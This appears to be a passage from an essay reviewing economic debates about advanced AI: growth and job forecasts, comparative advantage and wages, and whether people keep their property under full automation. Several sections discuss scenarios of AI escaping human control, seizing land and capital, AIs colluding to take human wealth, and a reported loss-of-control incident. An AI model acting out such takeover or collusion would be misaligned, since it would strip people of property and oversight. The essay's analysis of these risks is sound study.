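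These results are sensitive to assumptions that nobody can measure well yet. If the supply of capital responds only a third as strongly to higher returns as the model assumes, the average wage in the extreme scenario ends 9 per cent below its path without AI instead of 10 per cent above it. The finding that electricians do well also depends on leaving out robots, and that omission is a large part of why the projections stop at 2030.

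The extreme scenario has almost the same unemployment rate and labour share as Citrini's memo, which puts them at 10.2 per cent and 46 per cent. But the memo's economy is in recession, whereas this one grows by 15 per cent a year. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out business cycles, financial crises and the effect of lost wages on demand. Without that last effect, the model cannot produce Citrini's spiral, so its growth figure can't be used to refute the memo.

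### What the job figures can tell us so far

The main evidence that disruption has begun comes from data on young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers, while older workers saw little effect. Their August 2026 update, though its title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, puts employment in this group 19 per cent below that of its peers.

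Other findings make it less clear that AI is the cause. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found a similar decline among young Danes but no link to whether their employers had adopted AI. If AI were responsible, one would expect firms that use it to be hiring fewer young people than firms that don't. Davis reported in 2026 that employment in highly exposed American sectors had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, but that wages there had not fallen. Gimbel and colleagues found the mix of occupations broadly stable.

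In their September paper, Korinek and colleagues still describe AI's effects on the labour market as relatively muted, even though measured use of AI has grown rapidly. Their two explanations are that AI will have modest effects or that the economy is at the very beginning of something much larger. Present figures are not enough to tell which is right, because all three of their scenarios start from the same readings in mid-2026 and hardly diverge before 2028. It is therefore a mistake to treat today's low unemployment as refuting the extreme scenario or young graduates' difficulties as confirming it.

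### Capability or diffusion

Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI affects 14 per cent of the economy's tasks, and that people use it in about 10 per cent of the instances when those tasks are done. AI is therefore used in roughly 1.4 per cent of all task instances. Both estimates are approximate, because the first comes from data on how people use Anthropic's model, Claude, and the second from a government survey of firms.

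Their formula multiplies capability by diffusion, so a shortfall in one offsets progress in the other. An economist can therefore expect very capable AI and still forecast ordinary growth. If AI could do every cognitive task in the economy with the large savings assumed in the extreme scenario, but firms used it for only a tenth of the work, productivity would rise by about 3 per cent. That is the same rise as in the substantial scenario, where AI is far weaker but firms use it four times as much.

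Many of the economists in the survey argued along these lines. They wrote that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that power plants and data centres take years to build. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and work that still needs a human at some stage.

Slow adoption explains the forecasts for 2030 better than those for 2050. By 2050, in the rapid scenario, firms will have had two decades to adopt machines that surpass people at most tasks. Yet the median economist still expects growth of only 3.5 per cent, with about a fifth of the labour force in white-collar jobs, much as today. Law and custom may keep people in those jobs, or some respondents may not have fully pictured the world they were asked to assume, but the forecasts alone cannot show which explanation is right.

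The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that people who disagree about AI's economic effects mostly disagree about how capable it will become. Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They separate the spread of forecasts that comes from differences between the scenarios from the spread that remains within each one. Differences between the scenarios account for only 5.2 per cent, according to the institute's figure, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). Better evidence about AI's abilities would therefore settle little among these respondents. But if most of them assume that even very capable AI changes growth by only a percentage point or so, the differences between the scenarios are bound to be small. The figure reflects their beliefs about the effects of such AI, which could all be wrong.

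### What the models take for granted

Neither study was designed to forecast whether people stay in control. Some economists in the survey mentioned extinction, war and social collapse, but as things that might reduce GDP. Such risks would barely change the median growth forecast, even if every respondent gave extinction by 2050 a 5 per cent chance. Loss of control might not lower GDP at all, since an economy that no longer serves people could still grow quickly.

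Korinek and colleagues say that they omit catastrophic risks and politics. Jan Kulveit complains in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* that economists often leave out such things without noticing. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what human workers do.) He argues that an economic model reduces a complicated world to perhaps ten numbers and a few equations. The mathematics is usually right, and the hard part is choosing what to keep. Economists made those choices for a world in which only humans own things, want things and make decisions.

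He asks anyone modeling a world with AGI four questions: whether AIs are agents, how the model handles their consumption, whether they own capital, and what system of government goes with the economy. The Anthropic model treats AI as a kind of capital with no aims. Output goes to consumption, investment and research, with nothing set aside for the AI's own purposes. Returns go to the owners of capital, who save as households do, and the government can collect a tax to pay for research. These assumptions are reasonable for the years to 2030 if AI remains under control, but they rule out a loss of control from the start.

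Another of Kulveit's examples concerns preferences, which economists usually take as given when they judge an economy by how well it satisfies them. He compares people living among far more capable AIs to a five-year-old living with adults. Parents can change what a child wants, often just by explaining consequences or suggesting something new, and the law protects children because they are easy to influence. If AI systems could shape adults' wishes in the same way, people might get everything they asked for without directing anything.

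He also doubts that the participants in a market can still be counted when an AI system, unlike a firm or a worker that is one party to a contract, can be copied, split and merged. The distinction between capital and labour, which both the survey and the model rely on, may also become less clear when machines that can be bought like tractors learn and make decisions as workers do. He notes that slave economies already made this distinction difficult.

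The replies under the essay were mostly friendly. One economist agreed that the old assumptions are very hard to challenge, because reviewers dislike unfamiliar models and editors avoid risk. Another commenter wanted market power added to the list, since most models assume strong competition and AI may reduce it. The sharpest objection came from a reader who accepted the general point but wanted an example of a model whose conclusions fail. This reader argued that forecasts of explosive growth or a shrinking labour share do not seem to be undermined if some consumers are AIs.

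That objection is right about such forecasts, because output can grow by 15 per cent whoever consumes it. The objection is much weaker against the conclusions people draw about welfare. Korinek and colleagues calculate that the gains in their extreme scenario are almost three times what cognitive workers lose, so there would be enough money to compensate those workers. But a government could use that money only if it belonged to people or firms it could tax. If AI systems held a large part of the capital and no one could tax them, compensation would be impossible, even if every output figure in the table stayed the same.

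Kulveit named Korinek as the best example of an economist who avoids these mistakes, and the September paper's list of omissions supports that.

### Output as a warning sign

Erik Hoel, an American neuroscientist, wrote *All the existential risk, none of the economic impact* in The Intrinsic Perspective before the release of GPT-5. He saw no sign of AI in the productivity statistics, but thought that people had already taken on a new danger by starting to create entities that might equal or exceed them in intelligence. He wrote that this danger could materialise in a few years or in a hundred, and concluded that the world had made a bad bargain. Hoel was not writing about warning signs, but if AI can become dangerous without raising growth, weak growth is not evidence that it is safe.

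A reader replied that an AI capable of destroying humanity would also have to be good at useful tasks such as programming, so it would almost certainly affect the economy. The point about ability is convincing, but the conclusion confuses what a system can do with what firms have already done with it. The economists in the survey expect those to be decades apart. They may be wrong, but anyone who predicts an ordinary economy because they expect AI to spread slowly cannot also rely on GDP for early warning of such a system.

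Daniel Kokotajlo argues that people could lose control of AI before it has raised output much, so economic growth may not serve as a warning sign. A company could train a dangerous system and use it in its own research for months before selling it, and nothing unusual would appear in the national accounts meanwhile. The attack on Hugging Face, a small-scale loss of control, came when AI was involved in little more than 1 per cent of the economy's work.

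People who expect slow diffusion can argue that it gives society time to correct errors, which is a better argument than one based on GDP. If a hospital adopts a diagnostic system that misses certain cancers, other hospitals can learn from the failure before they buy it. Regulators can write rules, and insurers can refuse cover. Slow diffusion protects society in this way when the harm comes from using AI widely and the early failures are visible and reversible.

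Slow adoption offers little protection against a system that is dangerous inside the company that built it. Such a system's ability to copy itself or break into other computers does not depend on how many offices use AI. Flight distinguished AI's progress in the laboratory from its spread through offices to calm fears about jobs. That distinction is bad news for someone worried about control, because capability could run far ahead of the experience that slow adoption is supposed to provide.

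AI may also spread quickly. In the extreme scenario, the share of affected work that people do with AI rises from 10 to 60 per cent in three and a half years, and in the substantial scenario it reaches 40 per cent. Korinek and colleagues assumed these figures, but they note that adoption of the leading language models has recently been even faster. A regulator who needs five years to write and test a rule would be too late in either scenario.

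Gradual disempowerment is a different problem because there may be no error to notice. The charitable foundation Kulveit describes does exactly what its founder wanted, year after year. If thousands of firms and public offices hand over decisions in the same way, the people who run them may all be pleased with the results, and GDP may rise. Slow diffusion would give people plenty of time to stop, but they would need a reason other than disappointing economic figures.

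## Whether human work keeps its value

Economists who doubt that AI will make workers worthless often appeal to comparative advantage, an idea that David Ricardo used to explain trade between countries.

### A worker who is worse at everything

Suppose that in an hour an AI system can draft 100 contracts or give 10 medical consultations, while a human worker can draft one contract or give one consultation. The AI is far faster at both, but the worker has the comparative advantage in consultations because each one means giving up only one contract, compared with ten for the AI. If she trades a consultation for five contracts, she gets five times as many as she could have drafted in that hour. The AI's owner also gains, because using the AI for the consultation would have meant giving up ten contracts. Any rate between one and ten contracts per consultation leaves both sides better off.

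This result guarantees gains from trade but not a living wage. Suppose anyone can rent unlimited computing for this AI at $5 an hour. An AI consultation then costs 50 cents, and no patient will pay the worker more than that for one, so she earns at most 50 cents an hour. Consultations are still her best choice, since drafting a contract would bring in only five cents. She also receives the whole gain from trade, because her 50 cents buys ten contracts, the best price she could get.

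The economy could grow a hundredfold without changing a clinician's wage. Her patients would be richer, but they would have no reason to pay her $50 for something AI could do for 50 cents. *On comparative advantage and AGI* asks how people who own no capital would survive if AI outcompeted their labour, and Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage alone does not explain how they would.

Whether a worker earning fifty cents an hour is poor depends on what the money buys. Working for herself, she could produce one consultation or one contract an hour. An hour's wage buys one consultation or ten contracts, so she has lost nothing in terms of things that AI can make cheaply. But she is in trouble if she also needs things that AI does not make cheaper, such as land to live on.

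### When computing stays expensive

Noah Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every task but thinks people could still have well-paid jobs. In the Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, he imagines computing power that can do $1,000 worth of doctoring in an hour, when a human doctor can do only $200 worth. The same computing power could instead do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering in that hour. Using it for medicine would give up $1,000, so the human doctor keeps her job.

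Smith's example still has a wage ceiling, but it is high. Matching the doctor's $200 of care would take a fifth of the computing power in the example, and that fifth could otherwise do $400 worth of engineering. This protects her only while all available computing power has much more valuable uses. If firms build so many chips that the best remaining use of the example's computing power is worth $1, using a fifth of it to replace her costs 20 cents.

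Smith denies that abundance could have this effect. He argues that a society with more AI is richer and so spends more, which keeps raising the value of AI's best uses. But total spending can rise while the value of one more chip falls. People now spend far more on household electricity than they did a century ago, for example, but pay much less for each unit.

He first published the essay in 2024 and has since added clarifications that make its claim more modest. He now stresses that jobs will last if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. Chip manufacturing might be such a limit, because the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years. Energy and land are not, since people need them too. If owners of AI can turn energy and land into more computing power, they may outbid everyone else for them. Noahpinion compares this to the Colorado River, where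 agribusiness uses most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short.

Smith expects governments to step in before people starve, and he favours laws that stop data centres from taking too much energy and land. He may well be right, but then political decisions protect the workers, and comparative advantage helps them only once those decisions are in place.

### Restrepo's economy

Restrepo's model assumes that AI can do all work and that computing power keeps growing. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work must expand as the economy grows, or its price will rise without limit. He gives food and energy production, national defense and science as likely examples. The economy can keep growing without any increase in the second kind, supplementary work, which he suggests includes arts and crafts, hospitality, the work of judges and perhaps academic economics.

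His main result is that machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. This seems to contradict Ricardo, whose principle might suggest leaving a few bottlenecks entirely to people. Suppose people grew all the food and AI did everything else. The output of everything else would keep doubling while the food supply stayed the same, so food would hold back the whole economy. It would soon be profitable to have machines grow food too, and human farmers would then be competing with them.

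A worker in that position is worth the computing power she saves. If it takes *c* units of computing power to do her job and each unit can produce goods worth *A*, then

wage = *A* × *c*

People in supplementary work earn less than this, because firms would automate their jobs if they earned more. A hotel receptionist might keep her job forever, but she could not expect her pay to grow as fast as the economy.

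Restrepo uses a thought experiment to show why workers as a group would still earn at least as much as before AI. In it, one worker in a thousand from every occupation moves to a zone without AI. There, they would produce as much per head as people did before AI existed. In a competitive economy that already makes the best use of its resources, this move cannot raise total output. The workers must therefore have been producing, and earning, at least that much outside the zone.

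The argument assumes that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. A zone without AI also needs farmland, and if data centres have made land expensive, the people there can no longer live as they used to. Restrepo acknowledges this problem but adds that wages and rents taken together would still rise, which would benefit workers who also own land. The 50-cent consultation is consistent with his result as long as food and housing also become cheap. If they do not, she could be worse off than before AI.

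His model also helps settle the disagreement with Smith. As computing power accumulates, the value of one more unit falls towards a floor above zero. Smith is therefore right that human work never becomes worthless, but more chips alone do not keep raising wages, though better technology can. Restrepo extends the model to an economy in which AI also does scientific research, and his equations imply that wages there grow as fast as technology improves. If computing power grows by 20 per cent a year and research gets harder at a moderate rate (β = 2 in his notation), technology and wages grow by 10 per cent a year and output by 30 per cent. Workers get richer in that case even though their share of income tends to zero.

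The fall in the labour share could take a long time. According to figures Restrepo cites, existing computers can together do about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain does between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸, so the computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Matching 8 billion brains would take at least 80,000 times as much computing power, or about 30 years of growth at the average pace since 2007. It would take much less time if an AI could do a person's job with less computing power than a whole brain, which seems likely for a lot of office work.

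How painful the transition is depends on what holds automation back. If computing power is scarce, firms automate each kind of work only once they can afford the computing power, and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful but the algorithms are missing, firms can use each new algorithm immediately. Workers may earn a large premium while machines cannot do their last remaining task, then lose it suddenly when machines can. This harms workers during the transition, even though average wages end up higher in the model.

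### Whether the tasks run out

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh compare an economy like Restrepo's with one in which some tasks always remain beyond AI. As Nottingham explains in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity, and automation works its way up the ranking. If complexity has no upper limit, people can always move to harder tasks, and labour can keep a large share of income. If it has a limit, a possibility they base on the brain's finite computing power, automation reaches that limit in finite time and the labour share collapses.

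Rising wages during automation do not show whether human work will keep its value. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, workers receive nearly all the benefits of automation until machines do about 80 per cent of tasks, and then wages plummet. Workers gain at first because the people who do the remaining tasks are scarce and valuable.

A new occupation can consist of old tasks, which makes it weaker evidence that tasks have no limit. Nobody worked as a prompt engineer in 2015, but a passage that Nottingham quotes breaks the job into things people did long before AI existed, such as deciding what one wants, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether it is good enough. If every new job recombines a fixed set of mental abilities, a machine that has all of them can do the new job as soon as it appears.

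Nottingham hoped that task complexity has no limit and that people could use AI to become capable of ever harder tasks. She changed her mind because of the objection that companies have a strong incentive to automate the hardest tasks if the people who do them earn high wages. The labour share may therefore fall even if complexity has no limit. But companies cannot automate a task that no machine is able to do, even with a strong incentive.

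### Work that people want people to do

Customers might still prefer a person to a machine that could do everything as well. Computers have beaten the best chess players since the 1990s, yet people still follow human tournaments. The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that people will go on preferring human podcasters, artists and lovers. He also notes that the share of Americans working in agriculture fell from 81 per cent in 1810 to 1 per cent two centuries later, and that the work they moved into was mostly unimaginable beforehand.

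Thompson disputes neither the economics nor the premise that AI could do every task. He adds that people value some work because a human does it. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell shows that even a weak preference of this kind could make a great difference. Let *K* be the quantity of goods that machines make and *L* the quantity of services for which people want a human. A consumer's satisfaction is

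10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only one, so this consumer would give up human services first. But each extra machine-made good adds less satisfaction than the one before, so someone who already has plenty of them will spend the next dollar on a human service such as a concert. With human services fixed at one unit, the formula implies that labour receives 9 per cent of spending with one unit of machine-made goods, 52 per cent with five and 99 per cent with ten.

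Trammell does not think the labour share will follow this path. Other things will stay scarce too, such as natural beaches. For some goods, such as weapons in a war, buyers want more than the other side has, so they can keep wanting more however many there are. Time also limits demand for human services, because an evening at a concert is an evening away from machine entertainment. If that entertainment becomes good enough, people might not go to the concert even if it were free. He expects the labour share to fall towards zero eventually, though he thinks wages may rise.

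The market for human performance is also small today. Trammell puts arts, entertainment and recreation at 1.1 per cent of US output, with wages in the sector below 0.6 per cent. In Thompson's own trade, podcasting, one host can entertain millions, so people could go on wanting human hosts and still need very few of them. Nurses and hairdressers can serve only one person at a time, so far more people would have work if customers preferred humans in those jobs.

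Some people also believe that humans ought to do certain work, whatever customers prefer. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. If society reserves enough of it for people, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything, but the economy gives up a growing share of its potential output. Nottingham objects that this protects people who already have those jobs at everyone else's expense. Others do lose out, but people who believe that only a human should send another human to prison hold that view on moral grounds, whatever its effect on efficiency.

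Restrepo tests the preference for human workers with the case of a sick child. If an AI system could diagnose and treat the child better than any doctor, few parents would refuse it because it lacked the human touch. Patients mostly want to get well, and they value the doctor's company much less. A preference for human workers will probably last longest where their company is the main thing customers are paying for.

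### Oks, Byrnes and the horses

David Oks's February 2026 essay became a focus for the argument because he was so calm. In the passage Daigle quotes in *Don't trust the robots, even if they won't steal your job*, Oks says it makes sense to combine people with AI if adding a person to a process improves on what AI produces alone, even if AI is better at each separate task. He also thinks that organisations are full of human bottlenecks that slow automation, that cheaper services will find more buyers, and that people will invent new jobs as they always have.

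The comparative advantage argument would hold even if AI could do everything, while the bottleneck argument depends on AI being unable, for now, to do everything by itself. The bottleneck argument is stronger for the next few years, because a company that wants to replace its claims department has to change its software, contracts and habits first. But a new insurer could start with AI and never have such a department, so bottlenecks inside old firms may protect their workers only until such a competitor appears.

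Critics of Oks mostly accept the principle of comparative advantage but reject his conclusion that ordinary people have little to fear. They argue that people can keep their jobs and still earn less, and that cheaper services do not always create enough extra work. People who pay half as much for tax preparation will not file twice as many tax returns. World output grew when manufacturing moved to China, but towns in the American Midwest did not get their lost factory jobs back.

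Oks's test leaves out the cost of keeping the person. A horse could still add something to a city's deliveries today, but it would need a stable and somebody to look after it. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that Ricardo's law did not guarantee that horses would be safe from the glue factory once cars arrived. Horses kept a comparative advantage in something, but their owners had better uses for the land and the time. Tabarrok (2025) reports in *What About The Horses?* that this argument was one of the most common replies to his claim that AI will not make human labour worthless.

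Much of the dispute over comparing workers to horses is about what AI will be able to do. A commenter on *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* argues that if AI is a perfect substitute for people and needs fewer resources, people will have a comparative advantage "only in theory", because it would be more profitable to use their food and energy to run more AI. Another commenter agrees with the logic but calls perfect substitution "a very big if". The International Center for Law & Economics' *Why humans are probably not headed for the glue factory* also accepts that firms would then move towards using AI for everything, and disputes only the premise.

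The comparison with horses seems sound as economics. It shows that a creature can have a comparative advantage and still not be worth feeding. But it is a poor forecast for people, who can own land and vote, as horses could not. Those protections come from law and politics, and they could fail even if the economics in this section is right.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks training in economics leads people to misjudge future AI. In *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, he objects to treating AGI as ordinary capital, like a machine for moulding plastic. By AGI he means a system that can found and run companies, do research, learn new skills and control robots. As with human workers, a larger number of such systems would find new things to do rather than run out of work. They would also become cheaper as firms made more of them, as manufactured goods usually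 do. Lower prices would lead to more AGI, which would lower prices further, so he concludes that the market for AGI could never settle into equilibrium.

One economically minded reader replied that a market can clear every day even if supply and demand keep shifting, and that shortages of chips or electricity could slow the process. Byrnes answered that engineers would redesign around shortages, since the human brain shows that powerful computing needs no rare materials. The reader is right about equilibrium. Restrepo's model, for example, has both a market price for computing power and endless growth. But if AI gets cheaper every year, as Byrnes argues, the most that the worker who gives consultations can charge also falls every year, and she depends more and more on her rent and food getting cheaper too.

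The same reader thought that the two sides differ mainly over what AI will be able to do. Byrnes objects to economists who have never considered AGI possible, but not to those who understand what it would mean and don't expect it soon. Smith and Restrepo both assume AI that can do any job, so they are not among the economists he objects to. For people who expect such AI, their conclusions deserve more attention than Oks's reassurance about bottlenecks, which applies mostly to weaker systems.

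### Being needed and being in control

Lasting demand for human work would be a strong defence against gradual disempowerment, because firms and governments would still need to keep people willing to work. It would do much less to prevent a takeover by AI systems with aims of their own. Thompson, who is optimistic about jobs, nevertheless writes in Stratechery that it is odd to imagine AI that can do everything yet remains under human control and subject to the property laws of 2025. He finds it more realistic that people would no longer be able to control it.

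People whose work is valuable can still be powerless. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved workers, which gave them a reason to keep those workers alive but not to free them. Smith also says his argument assumes that people own the AI, and he worries that AI might one day successfully demand ownership for itself.

Byrnes's last objection to economics textbooks is that they compare trade with isolation and tend to leave out robbery. Trade beats isolation for both sides, but the stronger side may do better by taking what it wants. Yudkowsky's example is the European settlement of America, where the settlers could trade with the Native Americans but also wanted their land. In the example of the contracts, trading with the worker saves the AI's owner five contracts for every consultation. If an AI that nobody controlled wanted the land under her house for a data centre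 and could take it without penalty, saving five contracts an hour would be a weak reason to leave her there.

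## Whether people keep their property when AI does the work

If wages come to buy very little, people will have to live on what they own or on what others transfer to them. The transition view therefore depends on people still owning the machines, or at least being able to tax whoever does. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel work out how ownership might develop among people. Trammell is the economist who modelled the demand for human services, and Patel hosts a podcast.

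### How a few families could end up with nearly everything

The essay starts with the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because saving by the rich used to lower the return on capital and raise wages. If a workshop keeps buying hammers, for example, it soon has more than its workers can hold, so the next hammer earns less and each worker becomes more valuable. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which supports the view that capital has not been a close substitute for labour, at least in the United States.

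Their first premise about the future is that AI removes this brake. When robots can do the work themselves, an extra robot is useful even without an extra worker, and labour's share of income falls towards zero.

The second premise is that some fortunes keep growing faster than others. Rich people can invest in private companies that are mostly closed to small savers, and such companies now hold 19 per cent of US corporate capital, up from 8 per cent in 2000. An earlier essay, discussed in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, predicted instead that if everyone has equally good AI investment advisers, everyone will earn the same return and the gaps between rich and poor will stay as they are. But that works only if people also save at the same rate. In Astral Codex Ten's example, investments grow a thousandfold in a year, so someone who saves half of a $50,000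 basic income ends the year with $25 million, while a neighbour who spends everything has only the next $50,000.

The effect is slower at lower returns but eventually just as large. Suppose two families both earn 20 per cent a year on their wealth. One starts with $10 million and reinvests nine tenths of its income, so its fortune grows by 18 per cent a year. The other starts with $1 million and reinvests half, so its fortune grows by 10 per cent.

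| Year | First family | Second family | Second family's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | $1 million | 9% |
| 25 | $627 million | $10.8 million | 1.7% |
| 50 | $39 billion | $117 million | 0.3% |
| 100 | $154 trillion | $13.8 billion | 0.009% |

The second family's annual spending rises from $100,000 to $11.7 million over 50 years, but by then it owns only a tiny share of the total.

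The third premise is that fortunes last. In the past, wars and spendthrift heirs broke them up, and entrepreneurs made new ones. Trammell and Patel expect AI to do the work of entrepreneurs, and they expect more families to use trusts that stop heirs from spending the capital. A family that did lose its money would have no wages to start again with.

If governments do not redistribute heavily, nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest when full automation arrived, or to their heirs, and especially to those who save the most. Many people would start with very little. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth after debts. The richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares held by households, and the poorest half own 1 per cent. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in housing, which does not help produce chips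 or robots.

### Taxing capital that can leave

Trammell and Patel conclude that a steep, worldwide tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop this. Full automation would make such a tax easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to let people keep most of their earnings to encourage hard work.

In other respects, taxing capital would be harder. Investors can rarely move a factory, but they can build the next one somewhere else. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and one of them raises its tax. If she earns 5 per cent a year and invests all of it in the other country, her capital there doubles in about a decade. If she earns 100 per cent, it doubles in less than a year. A robot factory needs no local workforce, so it could go to an empty desert, to international waters or into space. A tax haven that attracted most of the world's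 new capital might outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it.

Land cannot be moved to avoid a tax, but natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income, and a tax on them cannot raise more than that. Such a tax would do little about fortunes like those in the table, but it might still be enough to prevent poverty. If the economy grew to a hundred times its present size, 5 per cent of it would be five times everything the world produces today.

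The case for the worldwide tax therefore depends on whether one objects to poverty or to inequality. In Stratechery, Ben Thompson asks whether it matters who owns the robots if everyone's material wants are met. He thinks the essay's worry comes from people's habit of comparing themselves with others. Zvi Mowshowitz would gladly let others own galaxies if he had a thousand times what he has now and his family did not age or die, but he thinks people are right to be wary of inequality when wealth buys power.

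### What else has to be true

In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz accepts that the conclusion follows but says the essay relies on several unstated premises. The world must go on supporting human life. People, rather than AIs, must remain the main owners of capital and still make sensible decisions about it, even though AIs can think far better. Everyone must also respect people's claims indefinitely, however large they become. The tax also needs a human government that can collect it.

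The premise about sensible decisions depends mostly on alignment. Trammell and Patel expect AI advisers to manage everyone's investments, which works well as long as each adviser serves its client. An owner who can't follow her adviser's reasoning can't tell if it stops serving her. She might legally own her shares for decades after losing all control over them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to the premise that everyone will respect humans' property claims. In a remark that Mowshowitz quotes, he complains that people treat property rights as laws of physics, and says one might as well write "I OWN YOU" on an index card and wave it at the sea. Thompson also doubts that such capable AI would stay within today's property law. He adds that if AI makes nearly everything abundant, people themselves may come to think about property very differently.

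Trammell and Patel write that they only want to explore what follows if Piketty's model is right about a world in which capital drives growth, and if AI eventually creates such a world. They do not argue that property rights will survive. Making the argument conditional is a fair answer to the charge of overconfidence, but it repeats the habit Jan Kulveit criticises in economists of leaving institutions out of the analysis. It also limits the essay's practical use. Trammell and Patel suggest that people who want a share of the distant future should buy into private AI companies early and take unusual risks, but this advice is worthless if nobody honours the shares.

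Yudkowsky's remark shows that a title deed protects its owner only if someone enforces it, but not that AIs would gain by ignoring it. There is an argument that they would lose by doing so.

### Why AIs might leave human property alone

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi proposes giving future AIs with lasting goals, but not today's systems, the right to earn wages, refuse work, make contracts and hold assets. He thinks these AIs would not rob or kill people, even after human work had become useless, because they would depend on the same property system that protects people.

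Assadi's example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it all, and they would win any war over it. Assadi thinks they don't mainly because everyone else would then wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. He points to Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks seized factories and harvests. Industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, though a civil war was partly responsible.

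On this view, even an AI whose only goal is to get paperclips has a reason not to revolt, because it can earn money to buy them and a revolt might fail. Assadi adds that companies would have a stronger motive to solve alignment, because they could recover the cost of training an AI only if it chose to hand over some of its wages.

In the interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Daniel Filan pointed out to Assadi that Alaskans work and invest, so robbing them would make the country poorer. But if people produced nothing, he argued, AIs could take everything from them without losing any output, and AIs that still had useful work to do would have no reason to feel threatened.

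Assadi answers that those AIs will become obsolete too. If there are three generations of AI and the two most capable rob people for being useless, the oldest will expect the same treatment once nobody needs its work. It might go on strike, or destroy its own data centres to leave nothing to steal. Filan replies that the best AIs could take over the older ones' computers and run more copies of themselves, whereas Americans who conquered Alaska could not turn it into more Americans. He also thinks AIs may be easier to upgrade than people, which would give them less reason to fear becoming obsolete.

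The argument about alignment has a similar weakness. Filan says that if a company can train an AI to give away its wages willingly, it can probably also train it not to rob anyone, so property rights would add little safety. Assadi accepts that this would be true if the training were guaranteed to work forever. He expects the first such AIs to be easy to align but thinks the values of later generations may drift, and he wants a legal system in place before they do.

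Assadi has a professional interest in the question as chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to leading AI laboratories and whose founders favour full automation. If he is right that people will keep their property once machines do all the work, they have less to fear from that goal, and the company's case is much stronger. Mowshowitz replies that Assadi's proposal would not keep people wealthy, because AIs that are allowed to own capital will end up with all of it, even if nobody takes human property. If people are not losing their wealth fast enough, he expects AIs to agree among themselves to take it while respecting one another's property.

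### What happened to conquered peoples

Assadi argues from history that stronger groups seldom take everything. The Mongols planned to kill the people of conquered China and turn the land into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, pointed out that they could tax the people instead. The Spanish gave the Aztec royal family noble titles, which made Mexico easier to run. Some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule.

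These examples are less reassuring than they seem. The Mongols spared the farmers because farmers could work and pay taxes, and the Spanish and the British needed local help to govern. After full automation, people would have no such services to offer, and a conqueror could want only their property.

Assadi thinks the colonization of Tasmania is the closest case to what people fear from AI. The island's inhabitants had lived in isolation for about 10,000 years when Europeans arrived around 1800, and they had much simpler technology, though historians dispute some of the details. Settlers killed many of them, and the authorities moved the survivors to a penal colony, where most died. Unlike in the future Assadi expects, the gap in technology was enormous from the start and the two groups had never shared a system of property. He accepts that AIs may eventually be that far ahead of people,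 but he thinks people and AIs will have lived under the same law for a long time by then.

The Cherokees are a better test of whether shared law is enough. They had adopted modern farming and a government modelled on the American one, and they had treaties with the United States, but President Andrew Jackson's government still took their land. Assadi says this was irrational, because other tribes then stopped trusting American promises and fought harder. He may be right about that effect, but settlers went on trusting one another's title deeds, and nothing like the Russian collapse followed. A society can take one group's property and remain a safe place for everyone else to invest. When England expelled its Jews in 1290, the Crown took their houses and the debts people owed them, while Christian landowners kept their estates.

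Assadi answers that AIs would have no particular reason to draw the line between themselves and people. He expects rival organisations made up of both humans and AIs, and compares this to Amazon sharing a legal system with a man who sells ice cream on a beach, whom it does not rob. This is plausible while people still work in those organisations. Under full automation, people might appear only as shareholders. A rule that every AI keeps its property, whether or not it still works, would then protect obsolete AIs without protecting any humans. The ice-cream seller is also protected by police and courts that Amazon does not control.

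People could also lose much of their property without losing all of it. In Assadi's account, President Thomas Jefferson wanted to press the tribes into giving up most of their land in return for ploughs and training, since farmers need less land than hunters. Assadi calls this plan economically rational, though not just. AIs might press people into similar bargains. If people gave up a tenth of their remaining property in each of 20 such bargains, they would keep about 12 per cent of what they started with.

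Filan also worries about a chain reaction. Each AI might have only a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing anything, but once one has done so, the others have less reason to hold back. With 100 AIs acting independently, the chance that at least one would start the chain reaction is 39 per cent. Assadi finds this somewhat concerning and suggests that AIs might police one another.

His argument is strongest if many AIs of different abilities develop slowly and have to trade with one another. He acknowledges that it fails if a single AI rapidly outgrows the rest of the world, since that AI would not need anyone's trust. His rough guess is that the risk of extinction or human slavery is 5 to 10 per cent if the world follows his advice, and perhaps twice that if it does not.

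### Losing ownership without theft

Assadi expects AIs to control most property whether or not the world adopts his plan, because he thinks they will be better than people at most work, earn more and invest what they earn.

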